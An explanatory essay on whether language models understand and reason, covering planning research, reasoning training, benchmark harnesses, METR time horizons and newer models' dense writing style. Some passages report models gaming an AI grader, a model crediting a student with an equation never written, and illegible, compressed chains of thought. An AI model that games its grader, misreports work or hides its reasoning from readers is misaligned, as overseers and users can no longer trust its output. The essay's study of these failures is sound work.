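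Researchers used a method that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. Before the model wrote any of the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for words that rhyme with "grab it" were active, among them "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. The intended last word therefore shaped the words before it. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* presented the finding as contrary to the view that models are merely sophisticated autocomplete.

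Planning can be part of predicting text well. Poets choose their words with the rhyme in mind, so a system will predict those words better if it represents how the line will end.

It is uncertain how general the result is. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between information that a model's internal state contains and information that the model uses. A probe may be able to read the coming rhyme from the state at some point in the text, but the model uses that information only if swapping in the state from a poem with another rhyme changes the output to that rhyme.

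*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) strengthened or weakened models' features for a rhyme and measured how soon the new line departed from the original. In models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, the change was no greater than random variation between two tries. In models with 8 billion and 14 billion, it was greater, so the words leading up to the rhyme had changed as well as the rhyme.

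The least favourable result comes from *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tried to repeat Anthropic's experiment on open models 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Altering the line break did not affect the rhyme in any of them. The models may be too small to plan at that point, or the publicly available tools may be too coarse to detect it, since they distinguish far fewer features than Anthropic's. The evidence for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku still seems good, because the line changed when the researchers changed the plan. However, it shows planning over only about one line of verse, much less than a project would require.

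### What prediction leaves behind

Other evidence favours the sceptics. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should study a language model as biologists study an animal, by considering the problem that shaped it. For a language model, that problem is autoregression, which means predicting each word from those before it. Human backs ache partly because the mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs. McCoy and colleagues expected prediction to leave similar traces in models, even on tasks where probability should not matter.

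One test of GPT-4 used a simple cipher, in which the writer moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet and the reader moves it back. Each coded message has one right answer, but GPT-4 did much better when that answer was a likely sentence. It also did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones. A shift of 13 places is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12 it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

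The same group tested o1-preview, OpenAI's early reasoning-trained model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The model did far better overall than earlier ones but still did worse on problems with unlikely answers.

| Model and task | Likely answer or common version | Unlikely answer or rare version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, decoding a cipher | 51% | 13% |
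| GPT-4, reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| GPT-4, translating into Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| o1-preview, decoding a cipher | 92% | 47% |
| o1-preview, forming acronyms | 100% | 99.9% |

The row on Pig Latin, a children's code that rearranges the sounds in a word, compares a common variant with a rare one. The row on acronyms compares using the first letter of each word with using the second. o1-preview no longer seemed to do worse on rare tasks like this one until the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, it again sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also wrote more intermediate text before giving unlikely answers, which suggests that they were harder for it even when it got them right.

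McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected trouble, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, and both models are old by the standards of 2026. Still, the results show that these models do something between parroting and carrying out a rule. Nearly half the time, o1-preview decoded an improbable string of words that nobody had written before, which a pure parrot could not do, but a system that carried out the rule would do equally well however probable the words were. The models resemble somebody reading smudged handwriting, who combines the visible letters with a guess at what the writer probably meant, and their output drifts towards what people usually write. McCoy and colleagues suggest adding parts that involve no probability, such as a module that runs Python code.

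### Can text alone give meaning?

If meaning is a relation between text and things outside it, text alone might not supply it. Bender and Koller's argument is strongest for reference, the link between a word and the object it names. The octopus in their thought experiment could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects, no matter how many messages about coconuts it had intercepted.

But A needs good advice, whether or not the octopus could recognise a bear. The octopus has none partly because two islanders' chat contains little about fighting bears. A reader who had never met a bear could learn something useful from survival manuals, and the web contains many. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant because people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a system without their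 kind of understanding can only memorise, as Ned Block's machine did with its table of conversations. But the Othello network kept track of a board it had never observed and worked out legal moves in positions it had never met.

Bender and Koller also limit their claim more than people who cite it usually do. They exempt systems that learn from text together with photographs, or from examples in which people have marked how one sentence relates to another. They accept that a learner equipped to recognise unit tests in the Java code on GitHub could pick up some of Java's meaning, because these tests specify what a piece of code should produce from a given input. Today's chatbots have been post-trained on human preferences and on rewards for correct answers, and many were trained on images too. By the paper's own terms, these systems no longer learn from form alone.

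"Climbing towards NLU" considers software that learns to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. If it became as accurate as software that had such examples, the paper says, this would seem to contradict its conclusion that meaning can't be learned from text alone, or it might mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. The second interpretation protects the claim about meaning, but understanding then no longer predicts what a system can do. Someone who needs a contract translated cares whether the translation is accurate. The same problem arises with Searle's Chinese room.

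Bender has kept to her position. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text, and they treat "AI" largely as a marketing term. Her most durable argument, made with colleagues in 2021, is that a model's text can enter a conversation without any person being accountable for whether it is true. Evidence that a network represents a game board internally does not weaken this argument, and neither would proof that a model understands, because a company could still decline to stand behind what its model writes.

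### New problems

The claim that language models cannot solve new problems was the easiest to test and has held up worst. The largest versions of GPT-3 could do new sums with numbers of a few digits after pretraining alone, though this was hardly new mathematics. Research mathematics is a better test because an answer that nobody has found yet cannot be in the training text.

In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improved the best known bounds on several open problems. A bound is a limit on an unknown quantity, such as the largest number of equal balls that can touch another ball of the same size. AlphaEvolve's language models write computer programs, automatic tests score the programs' output, and the models revise the best programs. When a bound comes from an explicit construction, such as an arrangement of balls, other people can check it by calculation.

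Written proofs are harder to check. One solution is to write them in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. This check is far more reliable than a reader's impression, because fluent prose can't hide a false step from it, and other people can run it without trusting the model's developer. But Lean verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Mathematicians still have to judge whether that statement matches the theorem as described in ordinary language, and whether the theorem was already proved in an obscure journal. A model's proof without a formal version has much weaker support, since a fluent but unreliable system would produce long arguments that look right and contain subtle mistakes.

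A few correct, new results are enough to refute a claim that models *cannot* do something. Many of these results probably only recombine known techniques, but so does most mathematics by people, so recombination in this sense doesn't prevent models from solving new problems. A defender of the claim could better reply that a language model connected to automatic tests, or trained on checkable problems, is not the pure text predictor that Bender and Koller wrote about. Their argument can survive the new mathematics if it is limited to pure text predictors, but it then hardly applies to the systems that people now call parrots.

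## Did training models to reason close the gap?

Training models to reason had closed most of the gap by late 2026 on tasks whose answers a program can check. Models now solve research problems in mathematics, whereas a few years earlier they wrote good prose but failed at arithmetic. The gains are smaller and harder to measure in work that takes judgment, where nobody can quickly tell a good result from a bad one. Much of this difference comes from how the training works.

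### How reasoning training works

Developers start with a pretrained model and a large set of problems that have testable answers, such as maths questions with one numerical result or programming tasks with automatic tests. They then repeat these steps many times:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt is a chain of intermediate steps that ends in an answer, and the attempts differ because the program picks tokens at random.
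2. A checker, usually an ordinary program, compares each final answer with the correct one or runs the code. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0.
3. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the chains that earned a point become more probable and the others less probable.

This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own attempts instead of from examples to copy. Suppose a model works out multiplications in stages in 25% of its attempts and gets 80% of those right. In the other 75% it states an answer at once and is right 8% of the time. If each round of training doubles the odds that it works in stages, its accuracy rises even though it gets no better at either method (the figures are illustrative):

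| Rounds of training | Attempts worked in stages | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 26% |
| 1 | 40% | 37% |
| 3 | 73% | 60% |
| 5 | 91% | 74% |

Working in stages helps because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. The first digit of a sum can depend on the last column, so a model that states the answer at once has to work out every carry before it writes anything. A model that writes out the columns can read its earlier results from its own text. In practice, training also makes the model better at the individual stages.

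The method requires checking an enormous number of attempts, so the checker has to be cheap to run and nearly always right. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, cites choosing a new research direction as work that suits the method badly, because success is ill-defined and slow to confirm. Developers can ask people or another language model to grade such work, but training then favours whatever the grader rates highly. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but training with an imperfect grader could be expected to produce this kind of fault.

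Another weakness of checking only the final answer is that a chain of reasoning with a mistake in it earns the same credit as a sound one if it reaches the right answer.

### Scores on unfamiliar problems

Three tests show how fast reasoning-trained models improved on problems they could not have memorised. ARC-AGI-2 comes from ARC Prize, a foundation that builds puzzles to measure what people can do and AI cannot. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a collection of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI.

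| Test | Earlier best or notable score | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% |

The conditions differ in each row. OpenAI published the 95.0% in its launch table for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had replaced FrontierMath's original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42% of the whole collection. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 58%, so the corrections explain little of the rise from 5%.

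A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had described the effect in July 2026, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. In one game, no frontier model got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

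TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, not the 99.9% that many people used. That is still a very large improvement.

Astra's reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts, mattered much less than the harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with the effort set to "none", 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% even at "none". These figures suggest that keeping earlier conclusions helped more in these games than thinking longer about each move. They do not show that reasoning training was unnecessary, because the setting affects how the model behaves during the test, not how OpenAI trained it.

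ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public and counted how many actions each needed to finish a level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after AI systems could solve the games, because a machine might need far more trial and error. It still does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

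It is uncertain how much of this came from reasoning training, because models released a year apart also differ in size, training text and the tools they can use. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, attributes much of the recent advance in coding to tools such as code interpreters and programs that verify results. He may be right about how much tools contributed, but developers also use such tools to check results during training, so the two explanations overlap. A cleaner test compares a reasoning-trained model with an otherwise similar model without that training.

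### The Illusion of Thinking

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple made that comparison in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). They tested pairs of models, such as DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its standard model V3, on puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved jumping checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and getting a group of people across a river in a small boat.

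On the smallest puzzles, standard models did about as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest, both kinds scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models delay this collapse in accuracy but have the same fundamental limits.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) disputes that conclusion. Its human author, Alex, writes in the acknowledgements that Claude Opus did "the bulk of the writing", which doesn't affect whether the objections are right. There are three main ones:

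- Some puzzles were impossible. With a boat that holds three, no sequence of crossings works for six or more pairs of people under the puzzle's rules, so a model that failed had done nothing wrong.
- Models can write only so much in one answer. A Tower of Hanoi with *N* disks takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen.
- The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because a long solution may only repeat a simple rule. A model that can write a program for the Tower of Hanoi knows the method, even if it can't list every move.

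The objection that some puzzles were impossible is correct, but it affects only the river crossings. The objection about length depends on the size of the puzzle. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, a Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks needs more than 300,000 tokens, more than the models of the time could produce in one answer. Ten disks need about 10,000, well within the limit, so length would not explain a failure there.

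Small errors might explain the apparent collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of completing all 1,023 moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi is 0.999^1023, or about 36%. At 99% per move, the chance is about 1 in 29,000. Scoring a whole solution as right or wrong therefore makes a slightly imperfect model appear to collapse, much as it made arithmetic seem to appear suddenly in larger versions of GPT-3.

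*The Illusion of Thinking* is therefore good evidence that the models of 2025 could not carry out a simple procedure indefinitely, which Dai and Fan later found for counting as well, but it is weak evidence that they could not reason. Its finding that reasoning training helped on medium-sized puzzles has held up better than the claim in its title, since that finding came from comparing similar models.

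### Small errors over long tasks

The arithmetic of the Tower of Hanoi applies to any job in which one uncorrected mistake spoils the result. The table gives a model's chance of finishing without a mistake if errors are independent:

| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would get through a 100-step job only about 37% of the time. Cutting its error rate by a factor of ten lets it do a job about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Noticing and repairing mistakes has the same effect, so a model that errs in 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten errors does as well as one that errs in 0.1%.

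METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. Skilled people first do the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, to establish how long each one takes a person. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human working time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works.

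By this measure progress has been very fast. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The task set that METR (2026) introduced that January also has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest.

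The horizon is much shorter when a model has to succeed 80% of the time. Both models in the table were tested on METR's older set of tasks. The 80% figure for GPT-5 is METR's, as reported in a forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |

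The 50% horizon more than doubled between these two models, and the 80% horizon grew by two minutes. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and METR finds that the trends at 50% and 80% have been very similar over the years.

Independent errors cannot explain why Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than ten times as long as its 80% horizon. At 99% per step, a model's success rate falls to 80% after about 22 steps and to 50% after about 69, so the 50% horizon should be only about three times as long. METR's figures for GPT-5 suggest that jaggedness is the reason. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of its failures were therefore not due to chance. Some fairly short tasks were beyond it, and some long ones were easy.

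METR (2026) warns that people can't necessarily hand over tasks shorter than a model's 50% horizon, since some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Marcus says more bluntly that a graph based on 50% success does not address reliability "at all". METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

A curve of the kind METR uses gives success at task length *t* as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *h* is the 50% horizon. Fitted to the two figures for Opus 4.5, it has a *k* of about 0.585 and reaches 98% at about 22 seconds. That number should not be taken literally, because it lies far from most of the data and depends on the shape of the curve. But it shows that a 50% horizon of nearly five hours guarantees little about reliable work.

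Time horizons also vary by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than horizons for software and reasoning problems, although they were growing at similar rates. Computer use has improved since, so that range is probably out of date.

### Producing an argument and judging one

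People usually find it easier to check an argument than to come up with one. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, found the reverse in reasoning-trained models. They made 1,001 flawed solutions to maths problems by taking sound solutions and spoiling the reasoning while keeping the correct final answer. To do this, they removed a fact from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or replaced the solution with a circular one.

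Nine models and 195 people recruited online solved problems and graded solutions from 0 to 3. The grading instructions and examples explained why such flaws should lose marks. Any grade below 3 for a flawed solution counted as correct.

| | Solving the problem | Spotting flawed reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 75% |
| o1 | at least 94.7% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | at least 94.7% | 52% |
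| Claude Fable 5 | at least 94.7% | 83% |

When the final answer was also wrong, models caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions. They had trouble only when flawed reasoning came with a correct answer.

One of the circular solutions was to a problem about a boy with 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cited a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" as the reason there must be 20 trucks, without any calculation. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks. It credited the student with an equation the student had not written, that the trucks plus twice the trucks make 60, and called the invented principles unnecessary but harmless.

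Sun and colleagues suspected that models were working out the answer themselves and approving whatever agreed with it. To test this, they took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had accepted and raised the final answer by one without changing the reasoning. The models changed their verdict in 50% to 87% of cases. The researchers then left the text alone and replaced only the model's internal numbers at the position of the answer with those from the altered version. Verdicts changed in 52% to 86% of cases. The correct answer therefore helped cause the approval, at least in those four models.

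One would expect this from training that rewards right answers and ignores the steps. Sun and colleagues favour that explanation but acknowledge that they did not test it, since they never varied the training. They also found that several models built to judge solutions detected only 42% to 68% of the flaws. Developers often train such models by having another model finish a problem many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. If that other model is strong, it repairs gaps in the argument as it goes, so a bad step can get a high score.

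The comparison with people is imperfect because they saw only school-level problems, while the models' set also included harder ones, on which the models did worse. People were also close to guessing on solutions with a missing step. It is partly a matter of convention whether a skipped step makes a solution wrong, and a reader who can fill the gap at once might forgive it. A circular argument or a question that lacks a necessary fact is a clearer failure. Newer models were also much better than o1, and Sun and colleagues suggest that some developers may already have found ways to train for this. Developers seem able to reduce the gap, but it had not gone away by the time of GPT-6 Astra.

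### Checkable work

A checker is useful after training as well as during it. If a model solves a problem half the time and a program can recognise a right answer, at least one of four independent attempts will be right about 94% of the time (1 − 0.5^4), and users never have to see the failures. This works less well on tasks that a model always fails, but it makes a moderately reliable model very useful in mathematics and in programming with good tests.

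Formal verification also lets people use results that are too long for anyone to read. In November 2026, thezvi wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic had since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. A weekly newsletter is weak evidence for such a large claim, but if the proof exists, Lean can check every line.

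Reasoning training closed most of the gap on self-contained problems with testable answers. The remaining failures are mostly failures of reliability, and people can catch many of them by testing the answers.

Much work that looks checkable is only partly so. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an account of how the company's researchers use coding agents, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The success rates differed this much even though both kinds of task are part of the same company's daily work and code can at least be tested by running it.

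Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's figures to argue that real work is messier than METR's tasks, and that the 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends would predict. The figures support a large gap between METR's tasks and real work. They are less conclusive about whether that gap is growing, because researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. METR's own findings also suggest a large gap, since agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

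### Work that takes judgment

The evidence is thinner for work that depends on judgment, partly because the usual tests leave it out. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's admission that automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". Witkin concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since much knowledge work includes tasks like METR's, but a test made up of those tasks cannot measure judgment.

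*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), an update from METR, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored these evaluations and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Progress on the checkable tasks continued at an exponential rate.

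Two tasks are a small sample. Scoring philosophy is also a matter of opinion, so a low score may partly reflect disagreement with the people who set the standard. But the result fits the one from mathematics, where even strong models approved bad arguments. In philosophy there is no correct final answer to look for, so a model has to judge the argument itself, and training that rewards final answers gives it little practice at that.

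Reasoning training has probably helped somewhat with such work, since OpenAI's agents improved on messy research tasks as well as on benchmarks, but models are still not as good at it as they are at mathematics. A person who asks for a research plan or a legal strategy also cannot run a program to discard the bad attempts, so they have to judge the one they get by reading it.

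## Are the most capable models now harder to understand?

When no program can check a model's work, somebody has to read it, so the writing needs to be clear. During 2026, users complained that models' writing was often hard to follow. Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance* reports that when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, it said the model wrote more clearly than Opus 5, whose answers some users had found hard to follow. If the complaints are right, some newer models explain correct answers badly, whereas early chatbots wrote smoothly but got things wrong.

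Some indirect evidence suggests that the most capable models are now harder to understand. Researchers have found that many recent models overuse constructions that slow readers down, but they have not found that models in general become harder to read as they become more capable.

### Grammatical, clear and humanlike text

Grammatical text follows the rules of the language. Clear text lets its intended reader work out the meaning without undue effort. Humanlike text resembles what a person would write in the same situation. A sentence can have any of these qualities without the others (the ratings are rough judgements):

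| Text | Grammatical | Clear | Humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The new tests all failed on the old code, as they should." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "u shd prob run the tests again lol" | No | Yes | Yes |
| A long clause in a mortgage contract | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | Yes | Only to some programmers | Not very |

Claude Opus 5 used the phrasing in the last row four times in one coding session. Programmers call a failing test "red", so the phrasing seems to mean much the same as the first row.

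Clarity also depends on the reader. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng discusses "Claudish", a nickname for the compressed style of coding agents, which uses terms like "load-bearing" and "gated on". He says this style is surprisingly difficult for people who have spent little time with these agents, but that regular users come to understand it immediately. This is one expert's impression, but it suggests that part of the difficulty is unfamiliar jargon, which readers can learn.

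### Counting difficult constructions

The most detailed study is *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026). Mahowald is one of the linguists who distinguished formal from functional competence. The researchers collected text from 14 models: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, and five small open models from the Llama and Olmo families.

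| Setting | What the models did | Human text for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chat (12 models) | One conversation on each of ten topics, such as learning the guitar at 40 | Film and television subtitles |
| Coding (9 models) | One session on each of five public software projects, finding and fixing bugs | Posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites |
| Essays (14 models) | Ten essays on each of seven school assignments | 2,934 essays by American students aged roughly 11 to 18, all with high marks |

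Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, simulated the user in the chats and coding sessions. The researchers then counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading. The examples come from the models' replies.

| Feature | Example | Why it can be difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "leave the job you hate" | The object comes before its verb, and no word marks the start of the clause |
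| Verb made from a noun | "calendar it" | The reader has to reinterpret a familiar noun |
| Lifeless subject with a verb that normally needs a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." | The subject and verb don't fit together literally |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
| Long dependency | "A cat who can always get up and away is a much calmer cat." | Seven words separate "cat" from its verb "is" |
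| Rare word sequences | "verified red against the original" | Readers take longer over words they don't expect |

They measured rare sequences by counting word pairs that never occur in a large reference collection and by calculating how improbable each word is given the two words before it. They also adjusted dependency length for sentence length, since long sentences have more room for long dependencies.

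Human text is an imperfect comparison because people in films don't usually discuss mortgages or dog training. Clark and colleagues therefore also compared each reply with a paraphrase of it. They used a translation program to turn every sentence into Japanese and back into English, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. "Calendar it" might come back as "put it on the calendar". If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model had used it where a more ordinary wording was available.

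### What the comparisons found

In all three settings, nearly all of the nine larger models used more rare word sequences than the paraphrases did. The same was largely true of verbs made from nouns, inanimate subjects and relative clauses without "that". The models used relative clauses *with* "that" less often than the paraphrases, so they seem to be dropping the optional word more than adding relative clauses. In chat and coding, they also tended to use more stacked nouns and longer dependencies.

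Translation programs tend to use common wording, so they would probably make some human prose plainer too. But translating into another language and back changed rare word sequences little or not at all in text from the Llama models and the basic Olmo model, so translation alone can't explain the large changes in the other models' text.

In the essays, all nine larger models also used more inanimate subjects and rare word sequences than people did. Schoolchildren wrote the human essays, so it is not surprising that frontier models used more unusual wording. The researchers had no human figures for those features in chat or coding. In chat, most of the nine had longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that" than the subtitles.

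The Olmo family gives the best clue to the cause. All three Olmo models have 7 billion parameters, but one was only pretrained, one was trained further to follow instructions, and one was trained to reason. The overuse of rare word sequences grew from the pretrained model to the instruction-trained one and again to the reasoning model, where it was as large as in the frontier models. This links the style to later training. But the pretrained model could only write essays, so the full progression was seen only in that setting. A software fault also gave the reasoning model different system instructions from the others, and the comparison covers only one model family.

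The effects were smaller in essays. Dependencies in the models' essays were no longer than in the paraphrases, and the number of stacked nouns changed reliably for only two models. Clark and colleagues suggest that long exchanges may encourage compression, whereas an essay answers a single request. The dense style isn't fixed, since the same model writes more plainly when asked for a letter to a school principal.

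### The information-density hypothesis

Clark and colleagues propose that models have learned to pack more information into fewer words. Human languages balance ease of speaking against ease of understanding, because a sentence that listeners often misunderstand is of little use. Reasoning training rewards correct answers, whether or not a person could follow the wording. If there is also a limit on how much text a model can produce or take in, denser text leaves more room for solving the problem. Training on human preferences is a less likely cause, because researchers have found that it favours longer replies.

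They tested part of this idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The task was to turn a structured description, such as "eat, the cat, the fish", into one English sentence. The reward was

reward = 1 if the sentence is correct and properly formatted (otherwise 0) − *λ* × number of tokens

With *λ* at 0.03, a correct sentence of ten tokens earns 0.70 and one of eleven earns 0.67. Dropping "that" from "knew that the answer was wrong" therefore earns the model slightly more, although both versions counted as correct and nobody told it to be brief.

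Half of the 24 training runs had a second penalty, of strength *β*, for moving away from the original model's probabilities. In theory, the best compromise between the two penalties multiplies the odds of the shorter wording by e^(*λ*Δ/*β*), where Δ is the number of tokens it saves. The table applies this formula to a model that used both wordings equally often before training, with *β* at 0.04, the value in the experiment, and one token saved:

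| Length penalty *λ* | Odds of the shorter wording multiplied by | Share of shorter wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 56% |
| 0.03 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 12.2 | 92% |

In the experiment, the shorter wordings became more common as the length penalty rose. Without the second penalty, even the smallest length penalty led the models to drop an optional "that" more than 98% of the time. People, by contrast, tend to include "that" when the words after it are less predictable.

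The habit also spread to phrases the training had not included, such as "was sure (that) the door was locked". It spread less well to unrelated constructions. Only one of the four tested changed: the models came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house", and only in runs without the second penalty. The choices between active and passive sentences and between "to" and "in order to" did not change. For the fourth, the original model already wrote "all the cookies" instead of "all of the cookies" nearly every time.

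The experiment shows that a penalty on length can change a model's grammar without anyone intending it, but not that this happened to frontier models. Clark and colleagues say they could not study those models during post-training and have no evidence that developers penalised length in this way. Dropping "that" also does little harm to clarity, since few readers struggle with "the job you hate". Noun stacks and invented verbs are more likely to confuse people, but the experiment did not test whether a length penalty produces them.

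Some support comes from the intermediate steps that reasoning-trained models write before they answer. Anthropic reported that this text was somewhat denser in Claude Mythos 5 than in earlier models, with more jargon. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes reasoning with arcane metaphors and highly compressed sentences, and attributes it to training on checkable answers. The post also suggests that illegible reasoning may work no better than readable reasoning, in which case developers might lose little by discouraging it. However, nobody has shown that this style carries over to the replies models write for users.

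### Do people actually find the text harder to read?

Clark and colleagues counted features that had slowed readers in other experiments, often in sentences that researchers wrote to be difficult. They didn't test readers, so the Physics arXiv Blog (2026), in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*, goes further than the data when it says that readers are "paying the price".

*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) predicted a very small effect for news articles. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 articles in its own words without adding or omitting facts. They estimated reading times with a model they had trained on recordings of people's eye movements, including those of 360 people reading articles from *The Guardian*.

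| Average per article | Written by people | Rewritten by GPT-5.6 Terra | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 511.2 | 496.4 | −2.7% |
| Letters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 | +6.1% |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms | +1.6% |
| Predicted time for the article | 117.1 s | 115.6 s | −1.2% |

The rewrites used fewer words, but longer and rarer ones. The more GPT-5.6 Terra shortened an article, the more the predicted reading time per word tended to rise, as the information-density hypothesis would predict. But no reader would notice the 1.5 seconds saved on a two-minute article.

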